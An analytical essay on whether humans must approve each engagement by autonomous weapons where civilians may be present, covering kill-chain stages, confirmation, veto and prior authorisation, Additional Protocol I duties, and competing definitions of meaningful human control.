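# Human approval before autonomous weapons fire where civilians may be present

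## How a weapon comes to fire and where a person can intervene

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. To engage a target is to use a weapon against it, and each such use is an engagement. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. Guns that shoot down incoming missiles on their own have protected warships for decades, and Israel's Harpy, a drone that seeks out and destroys enemy radars, arguably met the definition in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Newer weapons attack a wider range of targets. In February 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and attack a target with no operator involved at any point. The description of it as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not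 a neutral source.

Governments, armed forces and humanitarian organisations disagree about whether a person should have to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon, at least where the target is uncertain or civilians may be nearby. States have discussed this in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. In November 2026 they gave their group of experts two more years, Anews reported, and left open whether any new rules will be binding. Agreement is difficult partly because people use "approve" for actions taken at different points in an attack.

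### The steps of an engagement

Militaries call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the "target" step, staff choose what to attack and get permission to attack it. Splitting that step in two and using plainer words for the rest gives seven steps: detect, track, identify, select, decide, fire and assess.

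A truck on a country road may be carrying a rocket launcher. Detection comes first, when a radar, a camera or an intercepted signal shows that something is there. Tracking means following the same object as it moves, and everything the crew learns about the truck depends on tracking it correctly. If a truck drives into a tunnel and a truck comes out at the other end, the crew may have to identify it again, and under Air Force doctrine they may even have to go back to finding it.

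The doctrine identifies a target such as the truck at three levels: whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of vehicle or aircraft it is; and, when possible, its intent. Crews use their eyes, the target's electronic emissions, and transponders that answer a coded query, among other means. Selection then means choosing this truck to attack from everything that looks hostile. To decide whether to attack it, staff check the truck against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may shoot), estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, match a weapon to the job, and obtain approval. According to the doctrine, this can be the longest part, because it involves the most tasks.

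Air Force crews are supposed to confirm once more that the target is hostile just before the order to fire. The weapon then travels for seconds or for many minutes, during which the truck may pull up beside a school bus. Assessment comes last and covers whether the weapon hit and whether to strike again. It may also be when people first learn that they misidentified the target, for example because the truck was carrying drainpipes.

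The steps do not always happen one after another. For planned strikes, staff start work 72 to 96 hours ahead and settle approval before the aircraft takes off. For targets that turn up during the day, the same work may have to fit into minutes, and commanders are encouraged to run the steps at the same time. According to the doctrine, compressing the work this way raises the risk of error. An armed drone can detect and identify a target almost at once with its own camera, and may fire without a long approval process. According to Modern War Institute, US Army brigades and divisions still rely on a different cycle, D3A (decide, detect, deliver, assess), in which the commander decides what kinds of target to go after before anybody has seen one.

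### Confirmation, veto and prior authorisation

A person can intervene in this sequence at three points. Under human confirmation, or sign-off, the weapon does not fire until a person approves that particular engagement. Under a veto, the weapon will fire unless a person stops it in time. Under prior authorisation, a person sets the target types, the area and the duration, and the weapon then attacks without further approval. These roughly match the popular phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

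| Arrangement | Popular name | When the person acts | If the person does nothing, or the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human confirmation | In the loop | After selection, before firing | The weapon holds fire |
| Veto | On the loop | While the weapon selects, decides and attacks | The weapon fires |
| Prior authorisation | Out of the loop | Before detection | The weapon fires |

Most of the practical difference is in the last column. When an operator is tired or distracted, requiring confirmation means that some real targets are let go, while relying on a veto means that some attacks go ahead without any person having considered them.

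Sources use these terms more loosely than the table does. Just Security applies "in the loop" to the weapons that the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous, and "on the loop" to those that run under an operator's supervision. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), instead puts semi-autonomous weapons on the loop, and gives the example of a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot once a person has chosen the target. That rifle works by confirmation, since it shoots only at targets a person has picked. A sentry gun that fires at whatever moves in a given area is harder to classify, because the commander can switch it off. The entry classes it as out of the loop because it both selects and engages targets, but acknowledges that the difference between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is one of degree.

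A workable test of a veto is whether the person learns of the coming shot early enough to stop it. An off switch alone does not meet that test. Writers differ on how much intervention they require, according to Elliot Winter's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* in JURIST, which draws on a literature survey by Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University. Some require only the ability to cancel or suspend an attack. Others add that the operator must have sufficient time, and the strictest require direct control at all times, which is more than even confirmation provides.

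The operator's role depends as much on how a force uses a weapon as on the weapon itself. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. Yet in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each target, which is confirmation. Diplomats in Geneva have had to choose whether to describe autonomous weapons by their capabilities or by how they are used. The chair of the talks explained in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that their working description depends on what a system can do. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn prefer to ask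 how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous.

Whether a person has approved an engagement or given prior authorisation also depends on how precisely they named the target. A commander who approves an attack on one formation of tanks that scouts have just found has approved an engagement. A commander who approves attacks on any tank in the valley until dusk has given prior authorisation, because the weapon will select the tanks. The Geneva chair drew a similar line: if personnel have named only a category, and the system picks the objects within it, the system still counts as autonomous. In a borderline case described by Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original approval covers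 a search for each tank.

Air Force doctrine allows headquarters to pass the authority to fire down to an aircrew, along with criteria that they must meet before releasing a weapon. This resembles prior authorisation, except that a pilot still has to judge whether the facts meet the criteria, and can notice something that nobody thought to write down. Putting the same criteria into a drone's software removes that judgement.

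### Software that proposes and people who approve

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to people but does not fire. A target it proposes is called a nomination. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which identifies potential targets and adds them to a work queue for commanders, according to Lyngaas (2026) in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. The distinction from autonomous weapons is clear on paper, since an autonomous weapon applies force, while a decision-support system produces a list and leaves the remaining steps to a person. American commanders defend their use of AI in the same way, by distinguishing AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*.

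Requiring approval looks less distinct from allowing a veto when the software detects, tracks, identifies and selects the target, leaving the person only the decision to attack. That decision can take a lot of work or almost none. An officer who watches the footage, asks what the building next door is and consults a lawyer exercises some judgment. An officer who approves a nomination after a few seconds has no time to identify the target independently and so accepts the software's identification. Approval still differs formally from a veto, because the attack cannot proceed without it and a particular person is on record as approving it, but such a quick approval may be no more likely than a veto to stop a wrong nomination.

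How often AI targeting outpaces human checks is disputed. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this concern at a Washington hearing in September 2026. *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026) treats the claim that strikes go through in seconds as a misunderstanding. The tool described in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) does not oblige commanders to choose a target that quickly, but it makes their decision the slow step, which creates pressure to speed it up.

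The time an operator takes to give final approval is, on its own, weak evidence of how carefully people checked the target. A five-second approval can be the last of many checks on a target that analysts have studied for two days, or the only check on one that software nominated a minute earlier.

American planners expect to move from human confirmation to human veto. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported on revised joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon had approved in April but not published. The doctrine contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

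### What an attacker owes civilians

An attacker's duties do not depend on which arrangement is in use. They are set out most fully in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and is published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). By February 2020, 174 states had ratified it, according to WordDisk's *Protocol I*, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey had not. Customary law, which binds states through settled practice, contains some of the same rules. The aid organisation Diakonia notes that the ICRC's study of customary law includes the duty to take precautions.

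Distinction is the duty of the parties to a conflict, under Article 48, to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones at all times, and to direct their operations only against military targets. Under Article 50, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one. Under Article 52, an object is a military target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using a building that normally serves civilians, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

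Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The articles set no fixed ratio between harm and advantage, so somebody has to weigh the estimates of each and judge whether the harm is excessive. Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon the user cannot direct at a specific military target.

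Precautions are the practical steps that make the other two duties possible. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances prevent it. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. In a paper published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), a speaker at a round table in Sanremo wrote that this duty usually lasts until the attack, and sometimes continues during it, and falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to act. In the truck example, identification has to satisfy distinction and the decision has to satisfy proportionality, while precautions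 continue until the weapon lands.

These duties are hardest to meet in ambiguous settings, where several sources of ambiguity often occur together. Fighters and civilians share streets. A bridge, a van or a telephone mast may serve both at once, and the presumption in Article 52 helps little because it covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Fighters may also wear no uniform. Article 44 requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. In some situations an armed combatant cannot do so, and he must then carry his arms openly during the engagement and while the enemy can see him deploying for it. At other times he may look like a civilian. A civilian who takes up arms loses protection under Article 51 only while he takes a direct part in the fighting.

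A person's status can also change while he is being watched. Article 41 protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is too badly wounded to defend himself, provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It also covers anyone the attacker should have recognised as being in that position. It takes a second or two of video to tell a man putting down a rifle from one picking it up, and the video may be dark, jerky or out of date. Software can add further errors. In a 2023 submission quoted in Winter's JURIST article, the State of Palestine warned that a system might associate all men of military age with combat.

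### A ship at sea and a market town

At one end of the range is a warship on the open sea, under threat, with its close-in gun switched on. The US Navy's Phalanx, for example, uses radar to find incoming missiles and fires at them by itself. A subsonic missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the last three kilometres in ten seconds. In that time a sailor would have to notice a warning, understand it and press a button, and the gun would still have to hit the missile. A person can veto the firing in principle, but according to *Warfare*, a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". The crew exercise their judgement earlier, when they decide whether to switch the gun on, given what other ships and aircraft are nearby.

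Not much is lost by this on the open sea. The gun has one kind of target, hardly anything else flies straight at a warship, low and at that speed, and few civilians are likely to be nearby. The law is also less strict there. Defensive fire counts as an attack under Article 49, but the same article confines the detailed rules of that part of the treaty mainly to fighting that may affect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions". Switching the gun on is a much harder decision in a narrow strait with fishing boats nearby and airliners overhead.

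Some systems now apply the same idea on land. Winter reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog, which detects and tracks aerial threats such as drones and automatically aims a firearm at them. These targets are nearly as distinctive as a missile approaching a ship, but over land, bullets that miss may come down where there are people.

In the second case, an armed drone circles above a market town, searching for fighters who have mixed with the crowd. Detecting people is easy because they are everywhere. Tracking fails every few minutes as people walk under awnings and into houses, and each failure puts the identification in doubt. This case differs most from the ship in identification. Suppose that 2,000 people are in the market, 20 of them fighters, and that the drone's software recognises 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of everyone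 else. It will flag 19 fighters and 99 civilians, so only about one flagged person in six will be a fighter. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises wherever the people sought are rare in the crowd, so an accuracy rate that would be excellent at sea is a poor guide to how reliable the software will be in a town.

Suppose next that the flagged man really is a fighter, but he is buying bread. Whether killing him justifies the expected harm to people at the next stall depends on who he is and what he is about to do, and an image taken from above is unlikely to show either. The law requires more care here than at sea because the care an attacker owes rises with the risk to civilians. *Principle of precautions*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), makes this point about military operations generally. There is also usually more time to take that care, since a man buying bread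 is not an immediate threat. If a man on a rooftop is aiming a rocket at a passing patrol, however, there can be as little time as on the ship.

With confirmation, a person looks at the man and the crowd around him before the drone fires. With a veto, an operator supervising several drones may have a few seconds to object, and must already be watching the right screen. With prior authorisation, a person tells the drone at dawn, before the stalls open, to attack fighters in the district until noon.

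## Whether the laws of war already require human sign-off

Additional Protocol I has no article requiring a person to approve each engagement. Lawyers who think the law requires human confirmation anyway derive it from the attacker's general duties, chiefly those in Article 57. They must show both that a person, not a machine, must make the legal judgement about an attack, and that this judgement must concern the particular target the weapon is going to hit. A drone strike that kills a man in a market at eleven o'clock would not meet the second requirement if the last person to consider the attack did so at dawn, before the man arrived. Several of the main participants in the dispute accept only one of the two claims.

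### The argument that it does

Proportionality is a judgement about a single attack, weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and both depend on the time and place. Destroying a lorry may bring a large military advantage while it is carrying shells to a battle and very little a week later, and the harm depends on who is near it. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the treaty's words "concrete and direct" also exclude speculative advantage. Someone who does not know which lorry the weapon will hit, or when, seems unable to assess either the harm or the advantage.

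Advocates of confirmation also rely on Article 57, which places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They take this phrase to mean human beings. The ICRC infers from the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that instructions given in advance are not enough on their own, and Diakonia likewise holds that attackers cannot rely only on earlier estimates of harm. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites a 2016 argument by Richard Moyes that combines the two claims. Moyes argued that a machine may not identify and attack a military objective unless a person applies legal judgement to that specific objective at that time.

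The duty to cancel an attack is weaker support for a human sign-off requirement than it seems. An operator can have the power to stop an attack when the facts change without ever having approved the target. The duty also does not demand the impossible, since armies lawfully fire artillery shells that nobody can call back. Under the customary rule, the attacker must do everything feasible to cancel, so what the duty requires depends on what he could practicably have seen and done. The argument from proportionality is stronger.

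### The argument that it does not

On the opposing view, Article 57 requires the attacker to complete an analysis, but either a person or a machine may do it. Eric Talbot Jensen makes this argument in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), and adds that weapons may one day do the analysis at least as well as people. He also points out that states disagree about whether the law requires human judgement in selecting and engaging targets. In 2019 the Geneva experts affirmed that human judgement is "essential" to using autonomous weapons lawfully, but that wording does not specify when a person must exercise judgement or what they must judge.

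A more modest version accepts that a person must judge but holds that a commander can do so before launch. Several states took this position at the session that began in Geneva on 31 August 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The British delegate noted that Article 57 concerns expected effects and anticipated advantage. Singapore's delegate said that the standard is prospective and does not require perfect prediction. Israel held that a person may exercise judgement through the system's design and settings, mission planning and the decision to activate the system. Bangladesh objected that human involvement could then become merely remote or procedural. The British and Singaporean point is sound but incomplete. Even a pilot who watches the target through a sight is predicting what will be there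 when the bomb lands, but a commander at launch may be predicting hours ahead rather than seconds.

The duty to verify a target requires an attacker to take every feasible step, so it is not quite right to say, as some who take this view do, that the law sets a result and leaves the method to the attacker. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, recounts that the diplomats who negotiated the protocol rejected as unrealistic a draft that would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that a target was military, and instead required them to do everything feasible to verify it. A commander who took every feasible step and still hit a civilian vehicle has therefore not breached this duty, while one who skipped a feasible step may have breached it even if he happened to hit a tank. Whether the duty requires a person to confirm the target depends on whether it is feasible to have a person look,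 which will differ from one attack to the next.

Sari agrees with Jensen that the text does not require people to carry out every step of verification. He argues that applying the presumption that a doubtful target is civilian does not take a mind capable of doubt, because software can hold fire whenever its confidence in a match falls below a set level. Whether a reasonable commander would accept that level then depends on the quality of the software.

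### Control over effects

The ICRC holds that people must judge whether each attack is lawful, but does not conclude that they must approve every engagement. Its delegate told the Geneva session that existing obligations "do not necessarily demand direct human control over a weapon system itself". According to the ICRC, existing law instead requires users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

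In its 2026 position paper, the ICRC explains how a person could determine whether an attack is lawful when the weapon picks its own targets. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must make the legal judgment, and because nobody intervenes after activation, they must do so beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each engagement as an attack that starts at activation, much as several rules on mines apply from the moment a soldier lays one. At activation, the user must make sure that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period of operation, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. A user who sends a weapon after troop carriers, and could expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it too, has launched an indiscriminate attack.

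Commanders can meet such a demanding test only if they narrow the range of possible outcomes. The ICRC wants a treaty requiring this. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes, keep the weapons away from civilians and civilian objects, and require supervisors who can intervene and switch them off in time. The ICRC would not require approval of each engagement, and would accept prior authorisation within narrow limits, backed by a veto.

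A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is proposed because a person's legal status can change quickly and the change can be hard to recognise. For example, soldiers have no agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to talk. The ban would not cover a drone that attacks a person only after an operator has approved that attack, because the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. So for attacks on people, the proposal would in practice have much the same effect as a rule requiring confirmation.

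### Military objectives "by nature"

Under Article 52 an object can become a military target through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank, a warship or a military radar is a target by nature. A hill may become a target because of where it is, a bridge because enemy troops are about to cross it, and a hotel because soldiers are sleeping there. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military targets by nature.

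The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the August session, gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a time before it goes back to carrying civilians. Suppose soldiers board at 8:00, and a commander who knows this launches a weapon at 8:30 to find and destroy buses of that type on that road. The soldiers get off at 8:45, and by 9:00 the bus is full of families. A tank would still be a military target at that point, but the bus no longer is. Because its shape, heat and speed haven't changed, it still matches the weapon's target description, and the weapon attacks civilians even though the commander was right about the bus at launch.

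An operator who had to approve the engagement might have seen the families, or at least seen that the soldiers had left. The restriction in effect makes up for the lack of that check by letting the weapon attack only things whose status seldom changes. Under such a rule, an autonomous weapon could not attack a pickup truck with a mounted gun, but a drone operator who had watched the truck open fire could.

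An attacker must also consider more than a target's nature. A tank's crew may be climbing out to surrender, or may have parked it beside a clinic. The ICRC says that restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature carries a "significantly lower risk", not that it makes them safe, and it combines this restriction with one that keeps the weapons away from civilians. It also accepts that parts of its programme go beyond existing law. The restriction to targets by nature was in the Geneva chair's draft of December 2025 but not in the draft report of July 2026.

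### Verifying one particular target

Sari disagrees with the ICRC about timing. He argues that the duty to verify attaches to the specific person or object the weapon will strike. The duty has four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether that type of object is a military target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the attacker has checked. He calls the last part individuation. An attacker may know that rocket launchers are military targets without knowing whether the shape on the road is a launcher or a lorry. Practice supports him. Under the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, being on an approved target list is not enough, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to judge attacks lawful based on the character of the zone in which they took place.

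When someone activates an autonomous weapon, there is no particular object to confirm yet, so nobody can finish verifying the target. Sari argues that if only people may make the legal assessments, every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari avoids it by allowing the machine to do part of the verifying.

Sari compares two Israeli weapons to show how much can depend on the machine's interpretation. The operator of a Harpy chooses the area and loads a library of enemy radar signals. The drone searches for a matching signal, dives on its source, and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. The signal itself identifies the object as an enemy radar, so the machine has little to interpret. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that recognises targets in camera images. Its maker describes a pilot assigning a target to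 each bomb, but Sari imagines a version that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and artillery, ranks what it finds and chooses a target. That version would depend on learned visual features, which may not match the legally relevant ones, and it would have to keep tracking the right vehicle until impact.

The objection is persuasive about what verification involves, but how much it matters in practice depends on the setting. If nothing in the area except enemy missiles could match the weapon's description of a target, the commander has in effect verified each missile before it appears, and the ICRC's method works. The two accounts give different answers once other things that could match the description enter the area.

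Sari argues that nobody can assess proportionality until the weapon has chosen a target, which leaves three ways to comply. The weapon could send what it detects to a person, who would make the assessment. Software could make the assessment, though Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI cannot. Or the weapon could break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. A weapon that did this over a town would rarely attack, so under Sari's position an attacker who means to strike there needs a person to judge the particular attack.

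Under Sari's general rule, an attacker must, other things being equal, involve people in verifying a target if they can feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine can. The attacker need not involve them if doing so would take so long that the military advantage would disappear, provided that the machine can verify the target well enough and the benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely harm. On this reading, the law sometimes requires human confirmation as a feasible precaution in a particular attack, but not as a standing rule.

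### How long a judgement made at launch stays valid

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to attack tanks in an area of empty steppe, having checked that there are no civilians within 20 kilometres of its edge. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour would need 20 minutes to reach the area, so the commander can rely on the absence of civilians for that long without anybody watching. He can rely on it for longer if his troops block the road, since a person walking at five kilometres an hour would need four hours. A 15-minute mission fits within the 20 minutes. The newer Harpy NG can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to a passage that Jensen quotes, and the commander could rely on the absence of civilians for that long only if something kept them out.

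Now suppose the weapon is over a town and its blast endangers anyone within 50 metres. A pedestrian covers that distance in 36 seconds and a bus at 30 kilometres an hour in six. Any count of the people around the target is out of date within half a minute, so a commander at launch has to rely on a forecast of how busy the street will be.

A commander using an autonomous weapon might expect about five people near the target on average, but there could be none or 30. Under the ICRC's test, he must be able to justify a strike when 30 are there, because he can foresee that possibility. An operator watching the street could wait until it was empty. A commander who follows the test must therefore give up some attacks that would be lawful with an operator watching. If he plans on the average instead, he accepts that the weapon may strike when 30 people are there, which nobody watching would have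 allowed.

An operator's confirmation can also go out of date before the weapon hits. If a missile takes 30 seconds to arrive, a pedestrian can walk about 40 metres after the operator has approved the shot. The operator still has to predict where people will be, though over half a minute instead of a morning, and in a crowded street he also needs a way to divert the missile.

No rule fixes how long such a judgement lasts. The ICRC says the risk that it will go wrong grows with the size of the area, the length of the operation and the pace of change on the ground. Sari notes that Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute treated the question as open in 2021. The ICRC's delegate observed in Geneva that the measures under discussion set no maximum area or time.

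### Time pressure of the attacker's own making

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing on decision-support systems, rejects the excuse that a weapon works too fast for anyone to check. It argues that a party should not be able to create time pressure and then use it to explain why it took no precautions. The ICRC applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. Using one cannot justify omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon, and the rules may require the attacker to choose the other weapon.

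Article 57 of Additional Protocol I strongly supports the argument because it covers the choice of weapons and methods as well as their use. An attacker who chooses a weapon that nobody can interrupt, when a suitable one that an operator could stop was available, fails in making that choice, and a later lack of time to intervene does not excuse it.

Lack of time can excuse the warship from getting human approval because the enemy set the ten-second limit by firing the missile. The drone over the market has no such time pressure, so if its video link works and an operator is free to watch, only the attacker's own decision prevents a check. A rocket launcher that fires and drives away within five minutes is a harder case. If checking takes ten minutes, the launcher will be gone first, so the enemy has created the time pressure and Sari's exception may apply. The exception does not apply if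 an operator with live video could check in 30 seconds.

The argument that the law already requires human sign-off is weakest when speed is itself the military aim. An attacker may want to hit several hundred targets in one night so that the enemy cannot recover, even though none of the targets would move by morning. The attacker chose this pace, but it would be too strict to disregard it for that reason, because feasibility takes account of military considerations, including surprise, as well as humanitarian ones. The attacker still cannot claim that checking was impossible, only that it would have reduced the military advantage, and must then show that the gain from speed was worth the added risk to civilians.

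It is also unclear which alternatives count. The factors in the ICRC's legal casebook include protecting the attacker's own forces, the availability of alternatives and the need to keep some weapons for later targets. These describe what a commander has available. If his government has bought only drones that operate without a link, he has no slower weapon to choose. Human Rights Watch's wording refers to "a party", which could cover the government's purchase, even if it was made years earlier. Neither organisation cites a court ruling on the point, and whether the commander would be criminally responsible is a separate question. He can still decide not to attack, and proportionality may require that.

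## Definitions of meaningful human control

Existing law arguably lets a commander make every judgement before launch, so people who want a stricter rule have proposed a further standard, which most of them call meaningful human control. The phrase has attracted wide agreement, partly because its users mean different things by it. Some definitions require a person to approve each attack, while others let a commander set limits and leave the weapon to operate within them.

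### What Article 36 meant to exclude

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate on autonomous weapons in April 2013 with *Killer Robots*, a paper on British policy by the campaign group Article 36. In their 2019 report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini cite one earlier use, in writing on robotic warfare from 2001 or 2002, but credit Article 36 with making the idea central.

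A few weeks before the paper came out, a British defence minister assured the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. The Ministry of Defence had taken a different position in a 2011 doctrine note, which described a drone that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports back so that a person can authorise an attack. The ministry said that letting the drone fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step" and entirely legal, provided the system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other legal principles.

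If "human control" meant only that somebody had set the drone's mission, the government's promise of human control would exclude nothing, because nobody sends out a weapon without setting some limits. Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* control over *individual attacks*, with three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects, and why a particular object has been identified as a target. A person must take a positive action to initiate the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

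The requirement of positive action rules out a veto, since a supervisor who merely lets the weapon fire has not initiated the attack. Article 36 added that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the context and the effects. Switching the weapon on at dawn therefore does not count as positive action for all such attacks that follow, though a single attack may cover several objects. The group did not condemn ships' anti-missile guns outright. It noted that their supporters justify them by the operator's understanding of the sensor and by limits of time and place, and complained that the ministry had never explained how tight such limits must be.

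Article 36 (2015) also excluded control that amounts to no more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to. A drone that waits for such a press has only nominal human confirmation, which would almost never stop a wrong attack, whereas substantive confirmation often would. The phrase "meaningful human control" was thus meant to rule out both attacks without human approval and approval given without thought.

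Others soon used the term without the words "over individual attacks". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists the resulting readings. Control might apply to weapon systems, to their critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or to individual attacks. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, applies the term to selecting and engaging targets, while the ICRC prefers to speak of control over effects. The choice matters for the market-town drone, because a commander who can switch it on and off has some control over the weapon system but may know nothing about its individual attacks.

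### Conditions that a person and a weapon must meet

The campaign's fullest definition comes from *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), by Heather Roff, an academic, and Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36. The definition has four elements. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user must have accurate information about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the setting. People must act in time and be able to intervene in time. Somebody must be accountable to a certain standard.

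On their own these elements are less strict than they seem. For technology in general, Roff and Moyes let "timely" mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they allow another system to intervene. For weapons, the elements are strict because Roff and Moyes apply them to each attack. People must have control at the lowest level where somebody has to make a legal judgement, so a general's order for the whole operation is not enough. A weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to, and a person must make a separate legal judgement about each attack.

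Roff and Moyes' standard depends heavily on the meaning of "attack", as they acknowledge. An attack can involve several shots at several targets, and the law does not settle how far apart in space or time those targets may be. A salvo at one column of tanks is plainly one attack, but if a commander may also call a whole morning's hunt across a district one attack, a single order at dawn satisfies the standard. Roff and Moyes expect autonomous weapons to create pressure to stretch the term this way, and they want the standard partly to resist it. The ICRC lets the commander judge every engagement at activation, whereas Roff and Moyes let one attack cover several targets but require a new order for the next attack.

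*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) starts from weapons that armed forces already use. Its test case is a fighter pilot with a few seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies entirely on data from sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control. If they are right, meaningful control doesn't require seeing the target or having much time to decide.

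They arrive at three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- Operators have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Developers design and test the weapon, and forces train the operators, so that people can control it effectively.

This definition concerns the decision to use the weapon, which a commander who knows enough can make before launch. It does not require anyone to approve a particular target.

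Horowitz and Scharre describe two views of what a standard of meaningful human control is for. On one, it adds no new rule and only helps people who design and use weapons comply with the laws of war. On the other, which they call maximalist, it is a separate rule, so a weapon able to comply with every existing law could still be illegal. They ask the maximalists what problem would remain once a weapon did comply. Advocates have offered three answers: that nobody might be accountable when it malfunctioned, that people should keep moral responsibility for killing, and that one fault could cause a weapon to attack many wrong targets. Testing might resolve the third, which is a question of safety, but a low error rate would not resolve the first two, which concern responsibility.

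The pair argued in Just Security that a definition which excludes large numbers of weapons used without controversy for decades must have missed what is new about autonomy. That is a fair constraint, but it assumes that people control the older weapons well enough. Ingvild Bode's *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this. Bode studied air defence systems, which 89 states operate, and found that their operators often have little to do until they must suddenly decide within a couple of seconds, using a system whose workings they cannot fully follow. Such problems contributed to the shooting down of civilian airliners and to attacks on friendly forces. So the fighter pilot may be a sound benchmark, but a long service record is not enough to show that another weapon is one too.

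Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, approached meaningful human control through moral responsibility in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built on a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, as Liu and Xu recount in *Human-controllable AI* (2025). The theory holds that a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is the person's own and responds to reasons for and against the action.

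The two philosophers turned these conditions into "tracking" and "tracing". Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that any outcome can be followed back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

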